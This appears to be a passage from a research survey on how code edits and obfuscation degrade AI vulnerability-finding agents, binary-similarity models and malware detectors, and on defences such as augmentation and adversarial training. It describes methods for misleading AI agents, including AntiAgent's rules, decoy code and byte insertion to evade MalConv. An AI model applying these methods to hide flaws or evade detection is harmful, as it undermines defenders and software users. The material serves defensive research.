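Agents that can run code have coped well with simple edits to small programs. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) gave 13 model configurations a command line and Python and asked them to recover hidden text from 16 small security puzzles. The agents solved 98.0% of the original puzzles and 97.3% after renaming. Inserting one kind of redundant code lowered success to between 88.5% and 97.0%, depending on the kind. Success fell to 64.0% with four kinds combined, and to 28.4% with a tool that encrypts text and compresses the code.

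Almost all the failures (97.9%) happened because the agent reached the token limit, and very few were wrong answers. The combined edits also nearly doubled the number of tool calls. In this setting, the edits mostly made the agents do more work, and a larger token budget might have let some of the failed attempts succeed. Higher reasoning settings changed little. But the researchers had picked puzzles that models could already solve reliably, and in three of them the agent only had to run the program it was given.

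In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design on full-sized Python projects. They asked agents to fix 54 reported bugs. For each bug, every agent made 20 attempts on the original project and one on each of 20 randomly edited copies. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in only 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Costs rose in more of the combinations, by up to 23.0%. Sometimes an agent noticed the edits in the project's history and undid them. However, fixing a bug from a description is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so the drops may not be as small in security audits.

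Agents that can run code still miss vulnerabilities when decoys take up their time. Zhang and colleagues added unreachable code that looked vulnerable to 33 C and C++ projects. Their agents could build and run the programs and had three hours for each attempt, but the five models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities than in the original projects. The more effort a model spent on the decoys, the fewer real vulnerabilities it found. When warned that the code might contain decoys, one model still found 37.2% fewer vulnerabilities than it did in the original projects with the same warning.

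### Forty JavaScript applications

The November 2026 study by Tian and colleagues comes closest to a realistic audit. They collected 40 JavaScript applications, averaging about 37,000 lines, each with one known vulnerability. All the vulnerabilities became public after the tested models were released, so the models couldn't have memorised published reports of them. Four agents searched for flaws and could run code in an isolated sandbox.

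To build their method, AntiAgent, the researchers searched for edits that mislead an agent. They tried many changes on 40 other programs, ran an agent on each new version, and kept the changes that hindered the agent. They turned these into 111 fixed rules and inspected each rule by hand. Some rules make the movement of data harder to follow, while others make code appear to do something it doesn't. A language model chooses where to apply the rules but can't write its own edits.

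Tian and colleagues compared AntiAgent with a conventional obfuscator, JS-Obfuscator, and their own version of FPA, an earlier method for misleading language models:

| | Original | JS-Obfuscator | FPA | AntiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found by Codex (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 62.5% | 50.0% | 57.5% | 30.0% |
| Found by Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5) | 100% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 45.0% |
| Found by ZCode (GLM-5.3) | 70.0% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
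| Found by OpenAnt (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 87.5% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Project tests passed | 100% | 88.46% | 68.52% | 100% |
| Known exploits that still worked | 100% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 100% |

AntiAgent reduced the number of detected vulnerabilities by between 52.0% and 60.7% in relative terms. Codex's detection rate, for example, fell by 32.5 percentage points from 62.5%, a relative reduction of 52.0%. These reductions can differ from the attack success rate because a newly detected vulnerability would offset one that the agent now missed. Claude Code found every vulnerability in the original programs, so its two measures are the same (55%).

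The last two rows show that JS-Obfuscator and FPA broke many programs, and that the known exploit stopped working in three and seven applications respectively. Some of the flaws that agents "missed" may therefore no longer have existed. Code obfuscated with AntiAgent passed all 10,062 project tests, and every exploit still worked, so the AntiAgent results are much stronger evidence that the agents failed to find existing flaws.

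False alarms increased as well. After AntiAgent's edits, only 59% of Codex's reported findings were real vulnerabilities, down from 82%.

Warning Codex that the code might have been altered raised its detection rate from 30.0% to 37.5%. The rate reached 42.5% when the researchers also described the kinds of edit and removed comments and dead code first, but this was still 20 percentage points below its rate on the original programs.

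The results come from a deliberate attempt to mislead agents, so they are a poor estimate of the harm from everyday changes. In one comparison, a language model rewrote the programs in a single pass without the rules, and Codex's detection rate didn't fall. This contrasts sharply with the October study. The ability to run code may partly explain the difference, but the studies also used different languages, flaws and edits.

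### The cost to defenders

Both studies present their edits as a way for software owners to protect code from attackers' agents. The edits hide flaws without removing them, so the owner still has to find and fix them before an attacker finds them. Any flaw the owner misses remains open to attack, while an attacker who misses one can look for another or move on to a different program.

Owners can avoid some of the harm by auditing their original code and editing only the released copy, but outside researchers and companies that use the software may have only the edited version. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their edits could obstruct legitimate security reviews or help hide vulnerabilities in malicious code. They plan to share their tool only after reviewing each applicant's intended use.

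Natural edits are harder to avoid because developers make them all the time. Besides the missed flaw in Mongoose, Zhu and colleagues saw GPT-5.6 Sol's results change between successive versions of other projects. A company that audits only the latest version of its code could therefore miss a flaw that the same agent would have found in the previous version.

The audit report may not show this. Evron (2026) points out in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* that a report with no findings can mean the code is clean, the model overlooked a flaw, or the harness lost it before or after the model ran. The report usually looks the same in all three cases. Agents often miss vulnerabilities even without protective edits. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 code changes that each introduced a vulnerability. Grok 4.6 in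 Claude Code found 78.1% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol with a security plugin found 47.5%.

Defenders might use this sensitivity by running an agent on several versions of the same program and combining the findings. They could then test each proof of concept on the current version and discard any that don't work. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues tested this, and every extra version would add to the cost of the audit.

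## What happens when the classifier reads compiled code?

Most of the edits that mislead source-code models never reach a classifier of compiled code, because compilation removes comments, formatting, most unused declarations and usually names. Changing the classifier's input requires editing the machine instructions or making the compiler produce different ones.

### Edits to machine instructions

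Machine instructions mostly work on registers, small storage slots inside the processor with names such as `rax`. The common behaviour-preserving edits at this level are:

- **Semantic no-ops:** instructions with no net effect, such as adding a number to a register and then subtracting it again.
- **Junk blocks:** basic blocks of dead code that the program always jumps over.
- **Instruction substitution:** replacing an instruction with an equivalent one.
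- **Register reassignment:** keeping a value in a different register, which is safe if nothing else needs that register at the time.
- **Reordering within a basic block:** swapping instructions that don't depend on each other.
- **Reordering between basic blocks:** moving whole blocks to other places in the file and adjusting the jumps so that the blocks still run in the same order.

Uhm and colleagues give a simple pair of equivalent instructions:

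```
mov rax, 0
xor rax, rax
```

The instruction `mov rax, 0` copies 0 into `rax`, and `xor rax, rax` combines `rax` with itself bit by bit, which always gives 0. But `xor` also updates the processor's flags, which are single bits that record facts such as whether the last result was zero. The `mov` instruction does not change them.

This difference could undo the patch to `sum_header` that rejects any `n` above 16. A compiler might turn the check into a comparison, which sets the flags, followed by a "jump if above" to the code that rejects the length. Suppose `mov rax, 0` sits between the two, and a tool replaces it with `xor rax, rax`. The flags now record a result of zero, so the jump never happens and the function accepts every length, which brings back the overflow. The tool therefore has to check that no later instruction needs the old flags.

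Such checks are slow without the source code. Uhm and colleagues allowed two hours per binary for one group of edits, and 23 of their 620 binaries exceeded that limit. They tested each edit in this group on sample code but don't guarantee that every edited program is correct.

### Six models and 9,565 variants

Uhm and colleagues tested six binary similarity models on pairs of compiled functions. The 620 baseline binaries are programs compiled at four optimisation levels. About two-thirds come from coreutils, a collection of small command-line tools, so the results may not carry over to large applications.

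The researchers produced 9,565 variants using eight kinds of edit. They applied four of these, the "in-place" edits, together: instruction substitution, register reassignment, reordering within blocks, and reordering the instructions that save and restore registers. The other four were reordering between blocks, semantic no-ops, junk blocks, and obfuscation with Obfuscator-LLVM, a tool that changes the code during compilation.

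The table shows recall, here the share of matching pairs that a model recognises, before and after two of the tests:

| Model | What it reads | Input limit | In-place edits | Blocks reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | Control-flow graph with features of each block | None | 94.3% → 56.4% | 95.2% → 90.7% |
| Gemini | Control-flow graph with features of each block | None | 88.6% → 55.4% | 90.5% → 85.7% |
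| Asm2Vec | Instructions along random walks through the graph | 500 instructions | 81.9% → 73.3% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| SAFE | Instruction sequence | 512 instructions | 78.2% → 50.9% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
| Trex | Instruction sequence, after pretraining on short execution traces | 250 tokens | 90.5% → 83.1% | 89.7% → 86.1% |
| BinShot | Instruction sequence | 256 instructions | 95.3% → 27.1% | 97.2% → 3.6% |

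BinShot had the highest recall before the edits and by far the lowest after them. It reads instructions in the order they appear in the file and has no graph, so moving the blocks gives it a different sequence. Moving blocks doesn't change the edges of a control-flow graph, and Genius and Gemini, which use that graph, lost only about five points. Asm2Vec and Trex also did well, presumably because they learn from paths through the program, which don't depend on where a block is stored. SAFE is the exception among the sequence models, and Uhm and colleagues suggest that the way it weights instructions makes it less sensitive to their order.

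The losses from in-place edits are harder to explain. These edits don't change the graph either, yet Genius and Gemini lost more than a third of their matches. The edits might have changed the features of individual blocks, but when Obfuscator-LLVM substituted instructions, both models lost less than half a point. Because the researchers measured the four in-place edits only together, their results don't show which one caused the losses. Faulty rewrites could also account for some of them.

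### No-ops, junk blocks and altered graphs

Uhm and colleagues inserted up to 100 bytes at the start of each function, enough for about 25 semantic no-op instructions or 16 junk instructions. The no-ops reduced recall greatly for Asm2Vec, SAFE and BinShot, and moderately for Trex. They hardly affected the graph models Genius and Gemini, because no-ops only lengthen the first block. Junk code adds a block and a jump, which changes the control-flow graph, and both graph models lost some recall.

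Asm2Vec showed the opposite pattern and handled junk code better than any other model. Its random walks follow paths that the program could take, so they leave out blocks that the program always jumps over but include no-ops, which run every time.

Obfuscator-LLVM changes the graph much more. Besides substituting instructions, it can add bogus control flow, meaning blocks that never run, and flatten the function. The figures below are the recall of the three models that use control-flow graphs:

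| Edit | Genius | Gemini | Asm2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 90.5% | 78.8% |
| Instruction substitution | 95.0% | 90.4% | 78.2% |
| Bogus control flow | 58.9% | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Flattening | 27.9% | 29.4% | 59.5% |
| All three | 27.2% | 18.3% | 39.3% |

BinShot was relatively robust to flattening, and Uhm and colleagues conclude that it is better at inferring the underlying context. This is hard to reconcile with its collapse when blocks were only moved, since flattening also rearranges blocks.

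Other evidence supports the idea that graph-based models are sensitive to graph edits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving ML-based Binary Function Similarity Detection*, randomly deleted instructions from functions to estimate which features most influenced the similarity scores of 11 models. In all eight models that use control-flow graphs, the shape of the graph mattered more than any type of instruction. The other three, including SAFE and Trex, showed no such pattern. The researchers then gave unrelated functions identical graphs and equivalent functions different ones, without changing what any function did, and most of the models made mistakes. They partly blame the training data, which wasn't designed to include unrelated functions with the same graph, so training did little to discourage models from relying on the graph alone.

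### Input limits can help or hurt

BinShot reads only the first 256 instructions of a function, so an edit to the 300th can't affect its answer. But adding 25 no-ops at the start of a 300-instruction function pushes 25 of the original instructions out of view, so the model's input loses useful code as well as gaining no-ops. In a 100-instruction function, the same edit would add the no-ops without pushing any instructions out of view.

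Trex counts an operation and each value it works on as separate tokens. At two or three tokens per instruction, its 250-token limit covers only about 100 instructions, and 25 no-ops could take up a quarter of that space. Uhm and colleagues' tests don't separate the effect of adding the inserted code from the effect of losing the code it displaces.

An input limit also restricts the adversary, because code past the limit has no effect. For this reason, Uhm and colleagues gave every edit that inserts code a fixed budget of bytes or instructions. Genius and Gemini have no input limit, so inserted code can't push the original code past a cutoff, but an obfuscator can still make their graphs much larger.

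### Missed matches and false matches

All the results so far concern false negatives, where a model fails to match two versions of the same function. In a false positive, the model matches two unrelated functions, which could make malicious code pass for a harmless library routine. False positives should be harder to cause, because the edited function has to resemble a particular target instead of just looking different from the original.

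Even so, Uhm and colleagues found it easy to cause false positives in BinShot. They searched for instructions that would make a function resemble a chosen target and added them as dead code. With at most 20 added instructions, the search succeeded for 61.1% to 98.3% of unrelated functions, depending on the target. The average over ten targets was 79.5%, rising to 99.7% with a limit of 100 instructions.

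The edited functions fooled the other five models much less often. Averaged over the ten targets, accuracy was 97% for Genius, 96% for Gemini and SAFE, 90% for Asm2Vec and 86% for Trex, whose design is the closest to BinShot's. Uhm and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same pairs before the edits, so the edits may not have caused some of these errors.

A broader test, in *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems* by Capozzi, Tang and colleagues, found that hiding genuine matches was easier than promoting chosen unrelated functions. It attacked eight models with a search that had access only to their similarity scores. Each model ranked a pool of 128 functions by similarity to an edited one. The search pushed genuine matches out of the top ten 95.81% of the time, but brought chosen unrelated functions into the top ten only 57.06% of the time. In a pool of 512,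 the rates were 98.28% and 33.76%. Random edits achieved 50.22% and 7.53% in the smaller pool.

The reported success rates for genuine matches appear to include matches that the model had missed before the attack, which attack success rates usually exclude. Each rate is almost exactly 100% minus the recall after the attack. For example, reordering instructions within blocks has a reported success rate of 30% against Gemini, even though Gemini ignores their order. The main finding still holds, because only about 4% of genuine matches remained in the top ten after the full attack.

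The search also produced different edits for different model designs. Against Gemini it never reordered instructions, and nearly half of its successful edits were branches that never run. Against SAFE, jTrans and Trex, which take instruction position into account, reordering made up 16% to 23% of the edits. High accuracy on unedited code again did not predict robustness. GMN, SAFE and Trex were among the best models before the attack and among the worst after it.

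Capozzi and colleagues also attacked a non-neural method that compares functions by their groups of four consecutive bytes. Its recall fell only from 69% to 60%. A likely reason is that inserting code leaves most of the original groups intact.

### A graph designed to survive obfuscation

In *ORCAS*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the benefits of a graph without relying on the edges that obfuscation changes. Their similarity model, also called ORCAS, leaves out control-flow edges and records which blocks dominate others. Block A dominates block B if every path from the start of the function to B passes through A. It post-dominates B if every path from B to the end passes through A.

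In the patched `sum_header`, the length check dominates the copy because no path reaches the copy without passing the check. Adding bogus branches between the two would change the control-flow edges, but the check would still dominate the copy. The graph in ORCAS also records where each instruction gets its values, which block it belongs to, and some limits on the order of calls and memory accesses.

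To test whether dominance is more stable than control flow, the researchers applied bogus control flow and flattening to about 1,800 functions and counted the changes needed to turn each original graph into its obfuscated version. For functions with more than 150 blocks, control-flow graphs needed an average of 1,084 changes and dominance trees needed 828, or 23.6% fewer. So dominance is only somewhat more stable. Flattening can break it, because once every block returns to a central loop, the graph alone may not show that the check must run before the copy.

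In the main test, ORCAS and seven other models had to match functions from four programs with their obfuscated versions. There were 100 wrong pairs for every right one. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and about 0.01 for random guessing in this test. HermesSim, another graph model, came second every time:

| Edit | ORCAS | HermesSim | SAFE |
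|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction substitution | 0.966 | 0.943 | 0.147 |
| Bogus control flow | 0.921 | 0.878 | 0.081 |
| Flattening | 0.939 | 0.892 | 0.080 |
| All three | 0.865 | 0.764 | 0.053 |

With all three edits, ORCAS leads HermesSim by 10.1 points on these averages, although the paper's text gives the gain as 12.1%. The dominance relations explain only part of this lead. Removing them lowered ORCAS's score by about four points with all three edits combined and by less than two with each edit alone.

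ORCAS was also better at finding known vulnerabilities in obfuscated programs. In the best case, it found all ten versions of a vulnerable function from OpenJPEG, an image library, in a pool of 18,719 functions. HermesSim's recall was 43 points lower. But all the obfuscated code came from Obfuscator-LLVM, and the study included no search for edits that would specifically fool ORCAS.

A high score on obfuscated code also doesn't mean that a model recognises what a function does. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested nine similarity methods on code from three obfuscators. It measured the chance that a method scores a matching pair above a non-matching one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The lowest score was 0.64 and the highest was 1.00, from HermesSim, which had trained on other functions obfuscated in the same ways. The methods then had to match programs that different people had written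 to solve the same contest problem, the compiled equivalent of Type-4 clones. HermesSim's score fell to 0.70, and SAFE scored highest, at 0.86.

Ordinary compilation can disrupt code similarity models as much as obfuscation does. In Fan and colleagues' tests, five of the nine methods, including HermesSim, Gemini and SAFE, scored lower on code that differed only in compiler, compiler version and optimisation level than on obfuscated code.

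### Why inserted bytes shift everything after them

Detectors that read raw bytes skip disassembly, so they have no instructions or blocks to analyse. MalConv, for example, divides a file into separate 500-byte windows, as *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes. Each of its 128 learned filters scores every window, and the model keeps only each filter's highest score.

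Suppose someone inserts ten bytes at position 1,000 in a file. Every later byte moves ten places, but the windows stay where they are, so each later window gains ten bytes at its start and loses its last ten to the next window. A filter weights each of the 500 positions in a window separately, so a pattern that has moved ten places can get a different score even though its bytes haven't changed. In a working program, other bytes would also have to change, because any jump across the insertion must now cover a greater distance.

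Input limits also matter for compiled code. The detector in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (2019) reads only the first 100 KB of a file. Under Eljamal and Hendawi's limit of 50,000 bytes, inserting 5,000 bytes near the start of a longer file would push a tenth of what the detector normally reads past the cutoff.

MalConv uses each filter's highest score wherever it occurs in the file, so bytes added at any position can affect the classification. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) suggests that this limited sensitivity to position may explain much of the model's fragility. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), adding optimised bytes to malicious files let up to 60% of them evade MalConv. That was the highest rate in a test of one early model, so it is weak evidence of how often current detectors fail. Researchers have since trained malware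 detectors on edited binaries and looked for ways to prove that a limited number of byte edits can't change the classification.

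## Does adding transformed copies to the training data help?

Augmentation adds edited copies of the training programs, with their labels unchanged. A model that learned to spot overflows by the name `buf` might rely on that name less if it also trained on copies with the buffer renamed. Augmentation usually helps against the edits used in training, but much less against other edits.

### Learning from copies of `sum_header`

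Suppose `sum_header` is in the training data with the label "vulnerable". Augmentation then works as follows:

1. A tool picks a behaviour-preserving edit, such as renaming `buf` to `packet`.
2. It applies the edit to a copy of the function and gives the copy the same label, "vulnerable".
3. It does the same for the other training functions, including the benign ones.
4. The model trains on the originals and the copies together.

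Using the earlier notation, training now reduces the average of

L(f(x), y) + L(f(t(x)), y)

over all training functions. A model that recognises the overflow only by the name `buf` has a high loss on the renamed copy. This pushes it towards evidence that both versions share, such as the unchecked length in the `memcpy` call.

Benign functions need transformed copies too. If a tool added dead code only to vulnerable functions, perhaps because the dataset had too few of them, the model could learn to treat dead code as a sign of a vulnerability.

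Even training on copies of both kinds doesn't force the model to ignore names. Suppose 100 training functions use the name `buf`, and 80 of them are vulnerable. Adding renamed copies doesn't change these originals, so `buf` still predicts the label whenever it appears. The model can still rely on the name in those functions and use other evidence in the rest.

Augmentation is still in use. *VulnScout-C* (2026) trains a small detector for C code, renaming identifiers and substituting equivalent expressions with a probability of 0.2.

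### Every training edit against every test edit

Before Risse and Böhme, researchers had mostly tested augmented models on the edits used in training or on similar ones, such as renaming with names chosen by a different method. Risse and Böhme tested whether augmentation also helps with other kinds of edit. They fine-tuned six pretrained code models as vulnerability detectors: UniXcoder, CoTexT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeBERT, VulBERTa and PLBart.

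The experiments used two datasets. The Devign dataset contains 26,400 C functions, 45.6% of them labelled vulnerable. The VulDeePecker dataset contains 61,600 C and C++ samples, 28.7% of them labelled vulnerable, mainly for buffer and resource-management errors.

Their 11 edits cover the common types:

- **Names:** rename the parameters or the function.
- **Order and structure:** reorder the parameters, or move the function's code into a separate function.
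- **Additions:** insert unexecuted code, a comment, white space, a call to an extra function, or a comment containing code from the training set.
- **Removal:** delete all comments.
- **Random choice:** apply one of the other ten edits to each function.

For each of eleven edits, the researchers trained a new model on data with that edit, then tested it on data with the same edit and on data with each of the other ten. This gave 110 mismatched pairs of training and test edits for every detector and dataset.

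A smaller example with invented scores shows how they summarised the results. Suppose a detector trained on unedited code has an accuracy of 70% on unedited test data. Its accuracy on edited test data, and that of three models trained on edited code, might be:

| Training data | Test data renamed | Test data with dead code | Test data with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66% | 60% | 66% |
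| Renamed | 69% | 59% | 65% |
| With dead code | 64% | 68% | 66% |
| With comments | 65% | 59% | 67% |

The procedure has three outputs, each an average change from the original 70%:

| Output | Losses in the example | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test data edited | 4, 10, 4 | 6 points |
| Same edit in training and test data | 1, 2, 3 | 2 points |
| Different edits in training and test data | 11, 5, 6, 4, 5, 11 | 7 points |

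Training on the matching edit restores four of the six lost points, but training on a different edit loses one more point.

### What the percentages mean

The real results followed the same pattern:

| | Devign's dataset (accuracy) | VulDeePecker's dataset (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, only test data edited | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Average loss, same edit in training | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
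| Average loss, different edit in training | 3.2 points | 5.9 points |
| Share of the loss restored by the same edit | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Further growth in the loss with a different edit | 30.2% | 77.5% |

The percentages in the last two rows are relative to the points lost when only the test data was edited, not to the detector's whole score. On Devign's dataset, the further 30.2% is less than one point of accuracy.

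The percentages are also averages of the detectors' separate ratios, so a detector with a small initial loss can have a large influence. On VulDeePecker's dataset, CoTexT's loss more than tripled, from 0.6 points when only the test data was edited to 2.0 points after training on different edits, which helps explain the 77.5%. The average loss grew by only about 37%, from 4.3 to 5.9 points.

The evidence that training on different edits brings no general benefit is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. On Devign's dataset, all six detectors lost slightly more after such training. On VulDeePecker's, four lost more, but GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa lost slightly less.

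The averages also don't show how much the effect varies between edits. On Devign's dataset, changing white space, renaming and removing comments lowered the detectors' accuracy by about one point or less. Calling an extra function lowered it by between 1.8 and 18.1 points, depending on the detector.

Transfer may have been harder because Risse and Böhme's augmentation edits every function in the dataset, replacing the originals. A model trained on functions with dead code therefore never sees one without it, so a renamed test function without dead code differs from the training data both in its names and in its lack of dead code. Keeping the originals and adding edited copies, as in the `sum_header` example, might have caused less harm.

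### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Augmentation trains a model on changes that should not change its answer, but not on any that should reverse it. A model trained on transformed copies of `sum_header` could learn that functions that copy a header and add up its bytes are vulnerable. It would then give the same answer after renaming, reordering or adding dead code, but it would also flag the patched function, which does the same job. Copies with dead code could make this worse by teaching the model that an extra `if` statement doesn't matter.

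Risse and Böhme built a dataset called VulnPatchPairs to test whether detectors recognise patches. They took the functions labelled vulnerable in Devign's dataset and collected the patched version of each from its project, FFmpeg or QEMU. The new dataset has 26,200 functions, half of them patched.

| Training data | Average accuracy on Devign's test data | Average accuracy on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
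| Devign's dataset | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

A detector that gave the same answer for both functions in every pair would score 50%. CodeBERT scored 29.4% after ordinary training, so it must often have labelled the patched version vulnerable and the vulnerable one safe. Risse and Böhme don't explain why. The patched functions were collected separately, so they might differ in some incidental way, such as formatting.

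Training on pairs helped the detectors recognise patches, but they did worse on ordinary test data than detectors trained on ordinary data. All these models were trained without augmentation, so the experiment doesn't show whether augmentation makes patches easier or harder to recognise.

*PatchCon* (2026) also trains on pairs of vulnerable and patched code, using a contrastive method, and reports better results on both ordinary detection and pairs. Vulnerabilities absent from the training data remained difficult for every model it tested.

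### Do broader or combined edits transfer better?

Risse and Böhme's study provides some evidence that training on varied edits helps. In one experiment, they applied a random edit from the set of ten to each training function, excluding the edit used in the test. This partly restored accuracy, whereas training on a single different edit did not. But the benefit may come from similarity as well as variety, because some of the edits are alike. For example, a model tested on one kind of inserted comment could have trained on another kind.

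Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, separated the type of edit from the way a tool carries it out. They trained CodeBERT to recognise Python solutions to the same programming problem as clones. They used four familiar types of edit: renaming variables, rewriting conditions, converting loops, and swapping the branches of `if` statements. They took one version of each from earlier work, then had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write stronger versions and design 20 new types of edit.

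During training, each program had a 50% chance of receiving one of the four familiar edits. Training on the earlier versions of these edits helped mainly against those same versions. Training on the stronger versions helped against both versions, but only slightly against the 20 new types. So a model can learn to handle weaker forms of an edit from stronger ones without learning to handle edits in general. Hooda and colleagues didn't train a detector on the 20 new types and test it on other types, so their study doesn't show how well training on a much broader set of edits would transfer.

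He and colleagues tested combinations instead. They continued the pretraining of CodeBERT on Java and Python code, showing it each function in its original form and with one of six edits. They then fine-tuned the model for clone detection and tested it on programs to which they had applied all the edits available for the language. One version of the experiment used only the ordinary pretraining task of restoring hidden tokens, which makes it close to plain augmentation:

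| Test set | CodeBERT, original programs | CodeBERT, edited programs | CodeBERT after training on edited code, edited programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 77.3 | 51.2 | 56.1 |
| Python800 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| C++1400 | 56.2 | 25.6 | 28.5 |
| POJ104 (C and C++) | 85.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |

The scores, out of 100, measure how well the model ranks programs that solve the same problem above those that don't. Training on single edits helped the model handle unseen combinations of those edits, even in C and C++, which the extra training didn't include. But it recovered only 5% to 28% of the original drop. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself, since He and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same amount of training on unedited code. On unedited POJ104 programs, the score fell from 85.5 to 83.9.

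The order of the training examples may matter too. *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning* (2026) introduced progressively harder obfuscations during training and improved results on both clean and obfuscated code. However, its models wrote descriptions of functions rather than classifying code. The paper suggests using the method for defect detection but doesn't report testing it on that task.

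After training, a detector can also classify several transformed versions of a function and combine its predictions. This could cancel out errors on individual versions, though a majority vote can't correct an error that the detector makes on most of them. Hort and colleagues tried three ways of combining predictions with VulBERTa and PLBart, using the 16 edits that had passed their manual check. None improved accuracy on Devign's dataset.

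### Diverse edits or correct labels?

If models mostly learn to handle the edits they see, an obvious response is to show them more kinds of edit. Simply adding more versions of the same few edits may not help. Hooda and colleagues propose a measure of diversity based on a detector's own scores. Let D be the largest distance the detector assigns between any two versions of a program that a fixed number of edits can produce. The diversity of a set of edits is then

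D with the whole set ÷ average D with one edit removed.

If D is 0.9 with the whole set and averages 0.6 when one edit is removed, the diversity is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A diversity of 1 means that removing an edit does not lower D on average. For the four familiar edits, increasing the number of implementations from 12 to 16 barely changed how far the search could move a program from its original. The 20 new types remained diverse as the set grew.

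But the new types are harder to apply correctly. Hooda and colleagues tried each edit on 1,000 programs and counted those that changed and still passed their tests. A conventional renaming tool succeeded on 989 and Gemini's version on 760. For the 20 new types, the count ranged from 11 to 840, with a median of about 270. A low count can mean that an edit rarely applies or that it often breaks programs.

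Tests can filter out many of the broken programs, but vulnerability datasets often contain isolated functions that can't be run. An edit could accidentally remove a flaw, for example by replacing the fixed-size buffer in `sum_header`. The copy would still be labelled "vulnerable" and would train the detector to flag safe code.

Augmentation also multiplies existing labelling errors. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign's dataset and found that 68 were vulnerable and 23 were not. They couldn't decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. Adding ten transformed copies of every function would turn the 23 wrong labels into 253.

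Transformed copies can improve training even when some are mislabelled. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which refactoring brought limited and inconsistent gains across code models. It also cites evidence that small changes, such as swapping two statements at random, can help even when they don't fully preserve behaviour. This is plausible if the edits rarely affect the label, but the risk of mislabelling is greater in vulnerability detection, where swapping a length check with the memory copy it guards can create a flaw.

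Some researchers create new vulnerable programs instead of editing old ones. *AVIATOR* (2025) argues that renamed or reordered copies are too similar to the originals to introduce new kinds of vulnerability. A language model can write more varied examples, but their labels may be wrong. *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) runs generated functions through a parser and asks a language model whether each function in a random sample contains the intended flaw. The parser can't tell whether the flaw is present, and the language model may make the same mistakes as a detector.

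### Retests on larger models

Risse and Böhme's result is based on six small fine-tuned detectors, the largest of which, CoTexT, has 222 million parameters. Hooda and colleagues and He and colleagues later found limited transfer from training edits to different test edits in models of similar size. Studies of larger models cover parts of the problem, but not this kind of transfer.

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They trained each model on vulnerable functions together with either their patched versions or unrelated benign functions. They also compared training on verdicts alone with training on explanations followed by verdicts.

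Models trained on verdicts and unrelated benign functions flagged 22% to 30% of the benign functions in a similar test set, but 94% to 95% of the patched functions in a test set that paired vulnerable functions with their patches. The rate for patched functions may be inflated. The same models detected about 97% of the vulnerable functions in the paired test set and only 80% to 85% in the unpaired one, although both sets drew their vulnerable functions from the same collection. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, some vulnerable functions from the test pairs could have been in the training data. A model that had memorised them would probably flag their patches too.

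Models trained on the pairs were 56% to 58% accurate when they gave only a verdict. About 56% of the functions in the paired dataset are vulnerable, so flagging every function would be almost as accurate. Greater size evidently had not solved the problem with patches.

Huang and colleagues also applied seven simple edits to the test functions, including renaming, comments and unreachable code. The F1 scores of models that gave only verdicts fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points. Those of models trained to explain their answers mostly fell by no more than 1.1 points. But these models missed more vulnerabilities, and their accuracy on the pairs was only 52% to 55%. Their stability is therefore weak evidence that they understood the flaws.

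*LLMxCPG* (2025) tested another language-model detector on edited code. On the PrimeVul dataset, its precision fell and its recall rose, which suggests that the edits made it flag more functions. Both studies edited only the test data, so they don't show whether a large model trained on some edits would handle others.

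## What do adversarial and contrastive training add?

Adversarial training searches for edits that make the current model fail and trains on them, whereas augmentation selects edits without regard to how hard they are for the model. Contrastive training teaches a model to represent equivalent programs similarly, often before it learns any particular task.

### Training against the worst edit

Write θ for the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. Adversarial training looks for the weights that achieve

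min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(t(x)), y), over all t in T(x) ],

where the average covers all training programs *x* and their labels *y*. The inner maximum is the adversary's search from earlier, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, applied to the edits that the search finds.

Training only on the worst-case edits could make a model less accurate on normal programs, so most versions of adversarial training also use the original programs. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual training loss as λ times the worst-case loss plus (1 − λ) times the loss on the original, with λ commonly set to 0.5.

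One training step on `sum_header` might go like this:

1. The model gives the unedited function a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable, for a loss of 0.11.
2. A search tries some edits. Swapping the declarations raises the loss to 0.13, adding `spare` raises it to 0.22, and renaming both `buf` and `total` raises it to 0.92.
3. The search keeps the renamed version.
4. With λ at 0.5, the combined loss is half of 0.92 plus half of 0.11, or about 0.51.
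5. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this loss, which makes the model rely less on the two names.

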